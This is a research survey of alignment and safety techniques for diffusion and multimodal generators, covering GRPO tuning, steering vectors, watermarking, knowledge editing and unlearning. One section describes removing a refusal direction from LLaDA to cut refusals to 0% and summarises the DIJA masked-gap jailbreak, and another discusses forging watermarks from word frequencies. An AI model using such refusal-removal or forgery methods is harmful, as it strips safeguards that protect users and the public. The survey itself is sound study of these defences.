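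Their method, STAGE, therefore compares the learned patterns behind the tokens. It weakens the update wherever a patch resembles the patch at the same position in pictures whose advantage has the opposite sign. It also rewards the model for keeping its uncertainty about the next token close to the original model's. Together, these changes raised GenEval only from 0.86 to 0.88 but improved general quality more. Ordinary GRPO had lowered the ImageReward score from 0.76 to 0.67, and STAGE raised it to 0.80. Chatbot answers can share passages too, and Ma and colleagues didn't run the same comparison on text, so it is uncertain how far the problem is specific to images.

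Alignment techniques from language models transfer almost unchanged only to image generators that produce one token at a time. Some newer generators draw a coarse version of the whole picture and then finer ones, producing many tokens in parallel at each scale. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) reports that this creates structural problems for GRPO. Other generators are hybrids. In *X-Omni* (2025), an autoregressive network produces tokens that describe the picture, and a diffusion decoder draws it. GRPO trains the autoregressive network to produce tokens that suit the decoder.

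### Refusal directions in text diffusion models

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked in LLaDA for a refusal direction like the one known from autoregressive chatbots. They computed the direction as the difference in average activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then removed it at every layer, position and denoising step. On 100 harmful requests, LLaDA's refusal rate fell from 97% to 0%, and the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled safe fell from 99% to 16%. By contrast, GCG, an attack designed for autoregressive models that searches for a string of text to add to the prompt, left the refusal rate at 96%.

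The method needed little adaptation, but diffusion changed where and when it works. In an autoregressive model, a token that comes before the user's request can't carry information about it. In LLaDA, each token can also attend to later tokens, and a direction computed from tokens before the request worked almost as well as one computed from tokens after it. Removing the direction in the first few denoising steps had a large effect, while removing it only in the last few did little. In image diffusion, the early steps similarly settle the overall layout.

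The direction also worked across languages. Refusal rates were initially at least 86% for both Chinese and English requests. A vector computed from English prompts cut the rate for Chinese requests to 1%, and one computed from Chinese prompts cut the rate for English requests to 3%.

When Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's vector to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, it had no measurable effect. They conclude that the way a model represents safety depends on its architecture. The experiment is weak evidence for this because they applied the vector directly, and the paper describes no step that translates one model's activations into the other's. Separately trained networks have no particular reason to use the same coordinates, even if they represent refusal in the same way. A vector from another autoregressive model would be a useful control, since it might fail in Llama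 3 too. Fitting a map between the two models first, as in the steering work in the next section, would be a fairer test of whether their representations match.

Developers can also steer towards refusal. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, found that signs of harm in LLaDA's activations are weak at first and grow during denoising, so a fixed strength will be too much at some steps and too little at others. At each step, their method measures how far the text written so far points in a harmful direction. If this score is $s$, the strength of the steering is

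$$g=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{s-\tau}{\delta},\,0,\,1\Big)$$

With a threshold $\tau$ of 2 and a width $\delta$ of 4, a score of 1 leads to no steering, a score of 3 to a quarter of full strength, and a score of 6 or more to full strength. The method steers only positions that are still masked.

The model normally keeps words it has already filled in, so a second safeguard checks the first block of 32 tokens. If a small classifier labels the block unsafe, the method masks it again, along with 80% of the user's prompt, and the model fills in both. On LLaDA, the two safeguards together cut the average success rate of three attacks from 41.4% to 22.7% on one benchmark and by about half on two others. The remaining successes came mostly from DIJA, an attack that surrounds masked gaps with harmful text and has the model fill in the gaps. Its success rate on the first benchmark fell only from 85.5%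 to 63.4%. On Dream, the reductions were small (18.5% to 17.3% on the same benchmark), and a simple safety reminder in the prompt did better.

### Watermarks when the order is not fixed

The usual green-list watermark depends on the previous token, which in a diffusion model may still be masked. One could watermark a token only when the previous one is already filled in, but if the model fills positions in random order, that happens at most about half the time. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on LLaDA and detected 63% of watermarked texts at a 1% false positive rate.

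Their own method averages over the tokens that might end up next door. Let $G(j,k)$ be 1 if token $k$ is green after token $j$, and 0 otherwise. The raw score of token $k$ at position $i$ then rises by

$$\delta\Big[\sum_j p_{i-1}(j)\,G(j,k)+\sum_l G(k,l)\,p_{i+1}(l)\Big]$$

Suppose the previous word will be "red" with probability 0.7 and "blue" with probability 0.3, and "car" is green only after "red". With $\delta=4$, the first sum adds 2.8 to the score of "car". Once the previous word is known, it adds either 4 or nothing, as in the ordinary watermark. The second sum favours words that are likely to make the next word green.

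The detector is the same as for autoregressive text. It detected 99% of watermarked texts averaging 275 tokens, and the watermark reduced fluency about as much as the simpler version did. LLaDA's average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.4 to 56.0. When Gloaguen and colleagues made the diffusion model write from left to right, the simpler version worked nearly as well as their own. Since only the order had changed, this is good evidence that the order causes the problem.

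A fixed green list avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on any other token. But it favours the same words everywhere, so an attacker can work out the list from word frequencies and forge the mark. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger et al., 2026) divides the vocabulary into three "colours", numbered 0 to 2, and links each token to the one two places away, if that one is already filled in. The model favours tokens whose colour makes the pair add up to a multiple of three. For example, if the linked token has colour 1, the model favours colour 2. The favoured colour changes from place to place, so word frequencies reveal little.

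TANGO detected 97% of unedited texts from LLaDA and 100% from Dream. Forgeries based on word frequencies always passed the fixed list's detector but never passed TANGO's, though an attacker who counted pairs of words had some success against TANGO. TANGO is less resistant to editing than the fixed list, because a deleted word breaks every pair that spans it. After random deletion of 30% of the words, TANGO detected 68% of LLaDA's texts, compared with 96% for the fixed list.

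A diffusion language model can fill in tokens in any order, and it can also use that order to embed a watermark. *dgMARK* (Hong and No, 2026) leaves the token probabilities unchanged and chooses which position to fill next, preferring positions where a likely token matches the secret key.

Masked diffusion language models can't use the image watermark that hides bits in the starting noise, because they always start from the same row of masks. The large capacity of that watermark therefore comes from continuous noise, not from diffusion in general. Autoregressive image generators generate tokens in a fixed order, so a green-list watermark could work on them much as it does on text. But the detector would first have to turn the pixels back into tokens, and even a small edit to the image could change many of them.

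### Which difficulties belong to diffusion

| Difficulty | Text diffusion | Autoregressive images | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exact probability for an output | Yes | No | Diffusion |
| Deterministic sampler that GRPO can't use directly | No | No | Flow matching |
| Conflicting updates to similar regions | Not tested | Yes | Probably images |
| Falling variety, reward hacking | Not tested here | Yes | Reward training |
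| Previous token may be missing | Yes | No | Order of generation |

Much of the extra work in tuning image generators on preferences therefore comes from using diffusion rather than from generating images. A developer who switched from a diffusion model to a token-by-token one could drop the likelihood estimates and the added sampling noise, but would still need a reward that reflects what people want from a picture.

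## Steering vectors that carry over from text to images

Adapting a training method to each new kind of generator takes work. It would be much easier to learn one change in a language model and use that same change in an image generator. Steering vectors, such as the refusal directions in earlier sections, are the obvious candidates. Adding one changes an activation $h$ to

$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers usually compute $v$ as they do refusal directions, by averaging the difference in activations between contrasting inputs, such as happy and sad sentences.

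LLaDA's refusal vector had no effect in Llama 3, possibly because nobody had translated it into Llama 3's coordinates. Even a good translation works only if both models represent the property being steered similarly.

### Do capable models converge on the same representations?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike internally as they grow, even if some learn from text and others from images, because they are all modelling the same world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

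The evidence came from scores that measure how similarly two models arrange matched inputs, such as pictures and their captions. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that bigger models can get higher scores even when there is no relationship between them. Many scores compare all the dimensions of both models, and the score that unrelated models reach by chance grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 30 and 40 layers have 1,200 pairs of layers, so the best score will be high partly by chance.

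Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by shuffling the pairing of pictures and captions many times, repeating the whole calculation each time, and counting only the part of the real score that exceeds what shuffling produces. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappears from measures of the overall arrangement, but agreement about neighbours remains. If one model places certain captions closest to a caption about a dog, the other tends to place the matching pictures closest to the picture of the dog. By chance, two models would share only $k/(n-1)$ of the $k$ nearest neighbours among $n$ inputs, or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,000. But the distances to those neighbours differ between the models. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

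Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the main evidence for the original hypothesis is neighbour overlap, which is a weak kind of agreement, while the hypothesis claims a very strong kind. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) says that some of the measured similarity may be spurious correlation, and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need a more active, task-based analysis.

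Steering can show that the similarity between two models has a practical effect, if a vector from one changes the other's output in the expected way. This test is demanding, because two models can place the same inputs close together even if some directions in one have no counterpart in the other.

### A safety direction from a language model

In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tried to make image generators safer with a direction computed in a language model. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing a safe and an unsafe version of nearly the same scene, such as a man lying still on a city sidewalk and a bloodied corpse in the same place. For each pair, they averaged the language model's last-layer activations over each prompt's tokens and subtracted the unsafe average from the safe one. The safety direction $v_s$ is the mean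 of these differences.

They then passed 27,000 harmless texts, taken from Wikipedia and photo captions, through both the language model and the generator's text encoder. After subtracting each model's average, they looked for a matrix $W$ that turns one set of activations into the other:

$$\min_W\ \lVert WH_s-H_t\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$$

The columns of $H_s$ and $H_t$ are the two models' activations for the same texts, and the second term keeps the entries of $W$ small (ridge regression). Because the map is fitted without the unsafe prompts, it can transfer the safety direction only if the relationship between the models on harmless text also holds for harmful content. Wikipedia covers wars and murders, so the harmless texts presumably included some violent vocabulary.

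The map can stretch or shrink a direction arbitrarily, so the method resets its length:

$$v_t=\beta\,\lVert v_s\rVert\,\frac{Wv_s}{\lVert Wv_s\rVert}$$

where $\beta$ compares the typical length of activations in the two models. If activations are three times as long in the target and $v_s$ has length 2, the transferred vector has length 6. Without this step, steering was weaker and less consistent. The generator then adds $\alpha v_t$ to its representation of every token in the prompt.

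The table gives attack success rates with steering vectors from Llama 3.1 8B on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The figures in brackets are FID on harmless captions, where higher means worse images.

| Vector added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% (29.2) | 28.6% (34.5) | 38.4% (31.5) | 30.4% (31.7) |
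| Learned in the target itself | 8.5% (35.3) | 9.6% (43.5) | 16.3% (34.6) | 9.1% (42.1) |
| Transferred, ridge map | 11.0% (35.5) | 12.4% (42.4) | 17.1% (33.9) | 10.5% (42.2) |
| Transferred, orthogonal map | 3.8% (34.4) | 3.5% (49.1) | 8.7% (43.1) | 0.2% (73.5) |
| Random | 28.1% (31.8) | 29.9% (36.6) | 22.2% (42.1) | 17.1% (45.8) |

The ridge vector closely matched the target's own direction in safety and picture quality on all four generators, which suggests that the map gave roughly the right direction. Vectors from Mistral 7B did about as well. Vectors from Qwen3.5 9B were weaker on the two Flux models, at 15.0% and 16.1%.

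The orthogonal map, which can rotate activations but not stretch them, gave the lowest rates of unsafe outputs but usually damaged the pictures. On Z-Image, it almost eliminated unsafe outputs but more than doubled FID, and a picture that has lost much of its content is less likely to contain anything unsafe. But on Flux1-Schnell, it beat the target's own direction on both measures, so that direction isn't the upper bound that Poppi and colleagues describe.

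The random vector's results weaken the argument more, because on Qwen-Image and Z-Image it achieved between two-thirds and three-quarters of the ridge vector's reduction. Some of the safety gain on those two generators could therefore come from disturbing the prompt in any direction. The ridge vector still removed more unsafe content and damaged the pictures less, so the direction matters there too. The Flux results are much cleaner evidence, because the random vector did almost nothing on those models. They also hold up on 1,000 adversarial prompts from another benchmark, MMA-Diffusion, where the ridge vector cut Flux1-Schnell's rate from 27.9% to 6.4% and the random vector cut it only to 20.0%.

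Larger language models didn't clearly supply better vectors, though one might expect them to if models converge as they grow. The 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5 gave similar results, while vectors from larger Llama and Mistral models preserved the images better but removed less unsafe content.

For video, Poppi and colleagues steered Wan2.2 on 286 prompts from a shortened version of T2VSafetyBench. With the orthogonal map, the attack success rate fell from about 75% at $\alpha=-3$ to about 7% at $\alpha=5$. That drop overstates the benefit, because a negative $\alpha$ pushes the video towards unsafe content, but the rate also fell from the unsteered model's level at $\alpha=0$, which is the fair baseline. The classifiers checked only four frames of each clip, so they could have missed brief or gradual harms.

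### The transfer stops at the text encoder

These experiments steer only the generators' text encoders, which are language models. The Flux models use T5-XXL, Wan2.2 uses a multilingual relative of it, and Z-Image uses the chatbot model Qwen3. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, which also reads images. The safety direction is therefore transferred from one language model to another, and the image network receives something like a cleaned-up prompt. This supports the idea that language models represent harm in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the image network represents harm in that way too.

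The result doesn't necessarily conflict with *No Safe Dose*, where removing a direction from the text encoder didn't reduce unsafe images. Removal only deletes the part of a prompt that already lies along the direction, while adding a vector pushes every prompt towards safety. Harmless prompts are pushed too, which is also why adding a vector somewhat reduces picture quality.

### Steering inside the image network

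Other researchers have steered the image network itself, using vectors computed in that network. FLUX's denoising network is a transformer with two kinds of block. In the earlier "double-stream" blocks, text tokens and image tokens have separate weights but exchange information through attention. The later "single-stream" blocks process all the tokens together with the same weights.

In *SHIFT*, Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) add vectors to the text tokens as they leave the double-stream blocks, and to a summary of the prompt that guides the whole network. To suppress nudity, they computed the vectors from 135 pairs of prompts. On I2P, steering reduced the number of exposed body parts that a detector found in Flux1-Schnell's images from 612 to 105, while the best of the erasure methods they compared left 342. FID on ordinary captions barely changed. They computed the vectors only at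 the first denoising step, and reusing them at every later step worked about as well as computing new ones.

The same vectors also worked in Flux1-Dev, a slower, closely related model, without any map between the two models. They cut its detections from 605 to 156, while vectors computed in Flux1-Dev itself cut them to 152. Related models can evidently share coordinates closely enough that vectors can be copied directly from one to another.

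*Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares places to steer in Flux1-Dev. Its method, SafeDIG, uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few learned features. SafeDIG learns these features from six kinds of harm, such as violence and hate. It then adapts to a seventh kind, sexual content, by keeping the features fixed and changing only the part of the network that turns them back into activations.

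| Where the steering acts | Flagged, sexual prompts | Flagged, all prompts | Disturbance to images (FID) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 16.5% | 24.7% | – |
| Text encoder | 12.9% | 20.5% | 1.4 |
| Double-stream blocks | 11.8% | 18.9% | 6.4 |
| Single-stream blocks | 14.7% | 24.4% | 11.9 |

The double-stream blocks gave the lowest rates, and Xue and colleagues conclude that safety features transfer best across harms in the middle of the network. However, the rates were only slightly lower than with the text encoder, and steering the double-stream blocks disturbed the images more. The late blocks were clearly worse. Their activations mix the meaning of the picture with details such as texture, so changing one probably disturbs the other. The complete method, which also predicts the best place to steer before training, lowered the two rates to 8.0% and 11.5%.

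Both methods compute their vectors from the image generator's own activations, so neither tests whether a safety direction taken from a chatbot would work in the image generator.

### One vector for writing and drawing

In a unified model, the same weights produce text and image tokens, so researchers can use a vector from one modality in the other without converting it. Zeng and colleagues did this for eight concepts in UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid. They built each text vector from 100 pairs of sentences such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". For the image vectors, they generated pictures and used an editing model to make two opposite versions of each, such as the same person looking happy and looking sad. They scaled every vector to length one and added it, with no further changes, to either the text tokens or the image tokens that the model was generating.

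A judge model compared each steered output with the unsteered output for the same prompt, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that showed more of the concept. The share of correct choices over 20 prompts, averaged over a range of steering strengths, gives a score $S$ between 0 and 1. Recovery compares a transferred vector with one made in the modality it steers:

$$\text{Rec}_{\text{img}}=\frac{S(\text{text vector on images})}{S(\text{image vector on images})},\qquad \text{Rec}_{\text{txt}}=\frac{S(\text{image vector on text})}{S(\text{text vector on text})}$$

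The judge agreed fairly well with human raters (Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The UniAR columns below are for its middle layers, and the last two columns are averages across all three models and their early, middle and late layers.

| Concept | UniAR, text to images | UniAR, images to text | All models, text to images | All models, images to text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
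| Emotion | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Age | 1.29 | 0.74 | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Cleanness | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Chaos | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Size | 0.73 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Distance | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Colour | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.07 | – | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.84 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.68 |

In UniAR, text vectors recovered 84% of the native effect on images, and image vectors recovered 74% of the native effect on text. Only the image average includes left–right position, because even UniAR's text vectors hardly changed position in text. Without position, the image average would be 95%, so transfer from text to images was considerably stronger than transfer the other way.

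A recovery above 1 may reflect a bad image vector rather than a very good text vector. At middle layers, image vectors averaged 0.83 on images in UniAR but only 0.44 in Emu3.5 and 0.43 in Liquid. A text vector that scored 0.5 would therefore have a recovery of 0.60 in UniAR and 1.14 in Emu3.5. Zeng and colleagues attribute the high recoveries in Emu3.5 and Liquid mainly to their weak image vectors.

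Each kind of vector also has its own range of strengths, which extends to just past the point where outputs break down. For images in Emu3.5, the range reaches 5 for text vectors but only 1.5 for image vectors. Recovery therefore compares what the vectors can achieve before outputs break down, not their effects at equal strength.

### Why the vectors transfer

In the middle layers of UniAR, a unified model, text and images occupy separate regions of activation space. The average happy picture is about 53 times closer to the average sad picture than to the average happy sentence. But some changes, such as those in colour and emotion, have similar directions in text and images. The cosine similarity between the text and image vectors was 0.60 for colour and 0.47 for emotion, while random directions would give about 0.03 at most.

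Across the three models, similarity between the vectors predicted transfer only moderately well. The vectors for size and distance had similarities near zero, yet the text versions still steered UniAR's images well. A network may respond to several different directions for the same concept.

Some vectors had effects that nobody had specified. A vector for formal rather than colloquial language put people in suits when Zeng and colleagues applied it to images. A vector for French rather than English added mansard roofs and also made people look more feminine. When applied to text, a vector for low image resolution made the writing short and vague. A developer who steers both modalities with one vector would need to check for side effects in each.

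Earlier work found less sharing. Wang and Li (2026) reported that text vectors steered images but image vectors hardly steered text. They mainly studied BAGEL, which has mostly separate weights for text and images. Kang et al. (2026) similarly found that transfer depended on model design when they trained unified models to understand or to generate images. Skills carried over consistently between the two tasks in models with a fully shared backbone and a single visual encoder, but little or not at all in loosely coupled models.

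How well a steering vector transfers also depends on the layer where it is applied. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Uni-X* that text and image training pull shared weights in conflicting directions mostly in the first and last layers, and less in the middle, where representations are more abstract. This fits the finding that text vectors steered images best from the middle layers in all three models. However, image vectors steered text best from the early layers in UniAR and the late layers in the other two.

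None of the eight concepts concerned safety. Zeng and colleagues hope that an intervention that makes a unified model's text safer would automatically make its images safer too, but results for emotion and colour are only weak evidence of that. Harmfulness depends on context more than colour does, and changes made by editing a unified model's weights have carried over less well than these vectors.

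### Refusal directions and images in the prompt

The closest evidence on safety comes from models that take in images and answer in text. D'Incà and colleagues used a refusal direction derived from text to make such models refuse more unsafe images. Their method strengthens refusal when an input's activation already points in that direction, but image activations had a large component in that direction whether or not the picture was safe. To correct for this gap between modalities, they first subtracted the average activation for randomly coloured images, which have no meaning but share whatever is common to all pictures.

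Before steering, the model Molmo2 refused to caption almost no images, safe or unsafe. With this correction, it refused 68.1% of unsafe images and 7.3% of safe ones. Without the correction, it refused 97.1% of unsafe images and 99.2% of safe ones, so the direction no longer separated the two groups. Zeng and colleagues didn't need a correction because they added a fixed vector instead of measuring where each input lay.

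The corrected method also raised Qwen3-VL's refusals on a video jailbreak benchmark from 28.8% to 88.2%. Most of the models kept their scores on general questions about images, but Qwen3.5's accuracy on one such test fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

Random directions seem to be less of a problem in vision-language models than they were for Qwen-Image and Z-Image. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the increase in refusals depended on the specific direction in 13 of 15 settings, or 11 after correcting for the number of tests. *Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that images contribute only weakly to refusal in these models and adds a training term to strengthen their influence.

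D'Incà and colleagues steer only the first token of the answer, because that token largely determines what follows. But the first token of an image is a patch in the corner, and it is unclear what the model would draw if that token were steered towards refusal.

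## Facts edited in text that do not appear in images

A steering vector works only while it is being added to the model's activations, so a lasting correction has to change the weights. Knowledge editing changes a small part of the weights so that the model writes a new fact, without retraining it from scratch. In a unified model, one might hope that the same edit would also change the images, so that a model edited to write that apples are blue would also draw them blue.

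### How an edit changes one fact

Many editing methods treat a layer in the middle of the network as a kind of lookup table. The sentence "The colour of the apple is" produces an activation $k$, and the layer's weights $W$ turn it into an output $Wk$ that leads the model to answer "red". The editor works out what change $r$ in that output would lead to "blue" instead, then builds the change into the weights. In the simplest version,

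$$W'=W+\frac{r\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^2}$$

which gives $W'k=Wk+r$, as intended. For any other activation $k'$, the output changes by $r$ times $k\cdot k'/\lVert k\rVert^2$. A sentence whose activation is at right angles to $k$ is unaffected, so the edit leaves unrelated facts alone. But a different sentence about apples, with an activation of the same length and a cosine of 0.3 with $k$, gets only 30% of the change.

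Practical methods edit many facts and spread the change over several layers. One of them, AlphaEdit, mostly confines the change to directions that other inputs rarely use.

### Text edits tested on images

*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (Gao, Yang et al., 2026) introduces UniKE, a benchmark that tests whether text edits carry over to images. Of its 2,971 edit subjects, 964 change a visible attribute such as colour, material or shape, and 2,007 change a relation that a picture can show, such as a person's occupation or a building's location. Most attribute edits have four image prompts of increasing difficulty. The first asks for the object alone, the second for the object in a realistic setting, the third for a scene with several other things, and the fourth for something derived from the object, such as a scarf inspired by a peacock whose plumage now has a floral pattern.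 This gives 5,535 test cases.

The image prompts reveal neither the old answer nor the new one, so a blue apple in a picture, for example, has to come from the edit. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL-235B judges whether each picture shows the new fact. The text test is easier to pass because it checks only whether the edited model's most likely next token is the first token of the new answer.

Gao and colleagues applied three editing methods to three unified models. The last two columns of the table give results for a remedy in which the model first writes down what it knows about the subject. All figures are percentages over all edit subjects.

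| Model | Editing method | Correct in text | Correct in image | States the fact when reasoning | Correct in image after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | MEMIT | 59.8 | 8.7 | 43.6 | 24.4 |
| | PMET | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 64.7 | 7.4 | 44.5 | 20.7 |
| BLIP3o-4B | MEMIT | 68.9 | 15.2 | 45.5 | 16.3 |
| | PMET | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| | AlphaEdit | 77.9 | 16.1 | 61.7 | 17.3 |
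| OmniGen2 | MEMIT | 58.3 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.2 |
| | PMET | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 76.4 | 11.5 | 58.9 | 17.9 |

Text success reached about 92% for relation edits in OmniGen2 with AlphaEdit, but only 13% of the images for those edits were correct. The best overall image score was 18.5%. Even that may overstate the effect of editing, because the results include no image score for unedited models, and a picture of someone at work could show the new occupation by chance.

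The text scores also overstate what the models can recall. Text success fell by roughly 70% when the sentence put the object in a realistic setting, even though the sentence still named the object and the attribute. Many edits therefore depend on the original wording, as one would expect from the simple formula above. The reasoning column is a fairer measure of recall in text because the reasoning prompt is worded differently from the edit. By that measure, BLIP3o-4B with PMET could state 53% of the new facts and draw 18.5% of them, so the gap between text and images is smaller than the headline figures imply but still large.

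All three models use a language model to read the prompt and a separate diffusion network to generate the image, and the edits changed only the language model. UniKE therefore can't show whether an edited fact would appear in images from a model that produces words and image tokens with the same weights.

Niu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?*, fine-tuned four unified models on text about invented characters, then asked for pictures that depended on those facts, such as one of a character's favourite fruit. Janus-Pro, which shares weights between text and images, got 4% right, the lowest score of the four. BLIP3o got the highest, 16%. Sharing weights is evidently not enough to make facts learned from text appear in images, but Janus-Pro is only one model and may have failed for other reasons.

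### A weak signal to the image network

Gao and colleagues trace the failure to the signal that passes from the language model to the image network. A small change in scores can change the language model's answer. If "red" has a raw score of 5.0 and "blue" has 4.8, adding 0.3 to "blue" makes it the most likely answer. The image network receives the language model's activations rather than its answer. Those activations come from a prompt that never asks about colour, and a slight change in them may not overcome what the image network has learned about red apples.

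To measure the change, they averaged the vectors that reach the image network into a single vector $c$ and compared it with the one from the unedited model:

$$d=1-\frac{c_{\text{edited}}\cdot c_{\text{original}}}{\lVert c_{\text{edited}}\rVert\,\lVert c_{\text{original}}\rVert}$$

For 100 cases edited with PMET, $d$ was 0.018 (a turn of about 11 degrees) in Ovis-U1 and OmniGen2 and 0.031 in BLIP3o-4B. BLIP3o-4B had the largest change and also drew the most facts correctly. Gao and colleagues followed the change through Ovis-U1's image network and found that its size stayed constant to within about 2%, so the signal was already weak when it reached that network.

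The paper attributes Ovis-U1's weaker signal partly to a fixed layer that compresses 4,096 numbers to 1,536 before they reach the image network. The layer keeps about 35% of the edit's squared size, close to the 37.5% it would keep of a random change. But it can't be the main reason the signal is weaker than in the other models, because even before the compression, the edit changed the activations by only 7.8% of their size, compared with 26% in OmniGen2 and 53% in BLIP3o-4B.

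The size of the change doesn't fully explain the result either, because BLIP3o-4B drew fewer than a fifth of the facts despite a large change of 53%. Gao and colleagues suggest that an edit can also point in a direction that the image network doesn't use. They didn't test this by strengthening or redirecting the signal, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

### Stating the fact before drawing

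If an edited fact doesn't reach the image network by itself, the model can state it in text before generating the image. UniKE uses a general template to prompt the edited model to recall facts about the subject and describe how it would look, without supplying the correct answer. The model then generates the image from the original prompt and its own description.

This improved the overall image score for every combination of model and editing method. The largest gain was 18.6 points, from 9.7% to 28.3%, in Ovis-U1 with PMET. BLIP3o-4B gained only about one point. It passes the whole text to the image network through a fixed set of 64 vectors, which may leave little room for the added description. In Ovis-U1, which passes every text token to the image network, the change $d$ rose from 0.018 to 0.154. This increase may not reflect the edited fact, because adding any paragraph to the prompt,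 even one that didn't mention blue, would move the average vector.

Many images still failed to show the right fact after the model had stated it. Shape was the hardest attribute to draw and size was the easiest. Among relations, occupation worked best because a uniform or a tool can show it, while a picture rarely shows who created something.

Niu and colleagues found a larger benefit in BAGEL. Reasoning before drawing raised its score on the invented characters from 6% to 44%. Most of the gain came from prompts that gave a character's name and required the model to draw an attribute, where accuracy rose from 10% to 63%. When the prompt gave the attributes and the model had to draw the matching character, accuracy reached only 15%. Language models have the same weakness in text, where learning that A is B often doesn't teach them that B is A.

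A model's written reasoning can also interfere with image generation. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UReason*, gave eight unified models prompts that require reasoning, such as a story in which the number of objects changes several times. Each model reasoned in text, wrote a refined prompt describing the picture, and drew it. BAGEL got 6.6% right without reasoning and 17.8% with it. When Yang and colleagues deleted the original prompt and the intermediate steps and kept only the refined prompt, its accuracy rose to 62.6%. The other seven models also improved. BAGEL could evidently draw many of the right pictures, but the other text, including numbers and objects from earlier in the story, caused errors.

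UReason suggests that UniKE's remedy might work better if the image network saw only the final description, though UReason doesn't involve edited facts. A chatbot could also write that description for a separate image generator. The new fact would then come from the description, and the image network would not have learned anything. The old fact may return whenever a request skips the reasoning step.

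### Facts learned from pictures

Facts learned from images also transfer poorly to text. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?*, taught three unified models facts about invented things through pictures alone. One prompt asked for a fictional player's jersey, and only the picture showed that the number was 10. The models then had to reproduce the fact in an image or answer a question about it in text.

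| Model | Correct in image | Correct in text |
|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 31.4% | 8.9% |
| GLM-Omni | 54.0% | 14.6% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Random guessing would score about 16% in text, so only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance. It drew the right jersey number 88% of the time but never stated it correctly. The image test reused training prompts, which makes drawing look somewhat easier but can't explain a score of zero in text. GLM-Omni, which trains on text and image tokens with a single objective, had the same problem.

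Li and colleagues improved the text answers by training the model on examples in which it draws a picture, describes it and then answers. They trained on half of the invented things and tested on the other half, where GLM-Omni's text score rose to 26.9%. Without the training signal for the pictures, the score was 13.7%, so learning to draw and answer together seems to matter.

### Unlearning in models that read images

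Some research on unlearning appears to show the opposite, because changes made through text work well in models that handle images. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to stop complying with unsafe requests about pictures. They prepared the examples to forget in several forms, including a text form in which a written description replaced the picture. The table gives the share of requests that the model refused or answered irrelevantly, which should be high for unsafe requests and low for safe ones.

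| Examples to forget | Unsafe requests | Safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 28.7% | 10.6% |
| 341 pictures with a generic question | 35.5% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 pictures with their questions | 35.3% | 15.9% |
| 1,000 in text form | 58.8% | 26.0% |
| 500 in text form, 500 with pictures | 46.6% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 in text form, 500 with pictures | 97.5% | 35.1% |

Text worked better than the same number of examples with pictures. The best result also used more examples, and it made the model fail on over a third of safe requests. Yao and colleagues got a similar result, 97.6% and 30.5%, by converting only half the examples to text. They chose the examples whose pictures would otherwise have caused the largest updates to the visual side of the model.

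This doesn't contradict UniKE, because LLaVA takes images as input but outputs only text. Training on text therefore acts directly on the behaviour to be removed, which is a written answer. An image generator's harmful output is a picture, produced by a part of the system that a text edit may barely affect.

Even in models that read images but don't generate them, unlearning from text carries over only partly to images. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to forget facts about 250 real people, places and other subjects, such as Taylor Swift's birthplace. With the method that caused the most forgetting, training on text alone cut accuracy from 85.1% to 49.8% when the question named the subject, but only from 82.6% to 71.0% when a photograph replaced the name. Training with photographs carried over better, cutting accuracy to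 62.9% on questions with names and 45.2% on questions with photographs.

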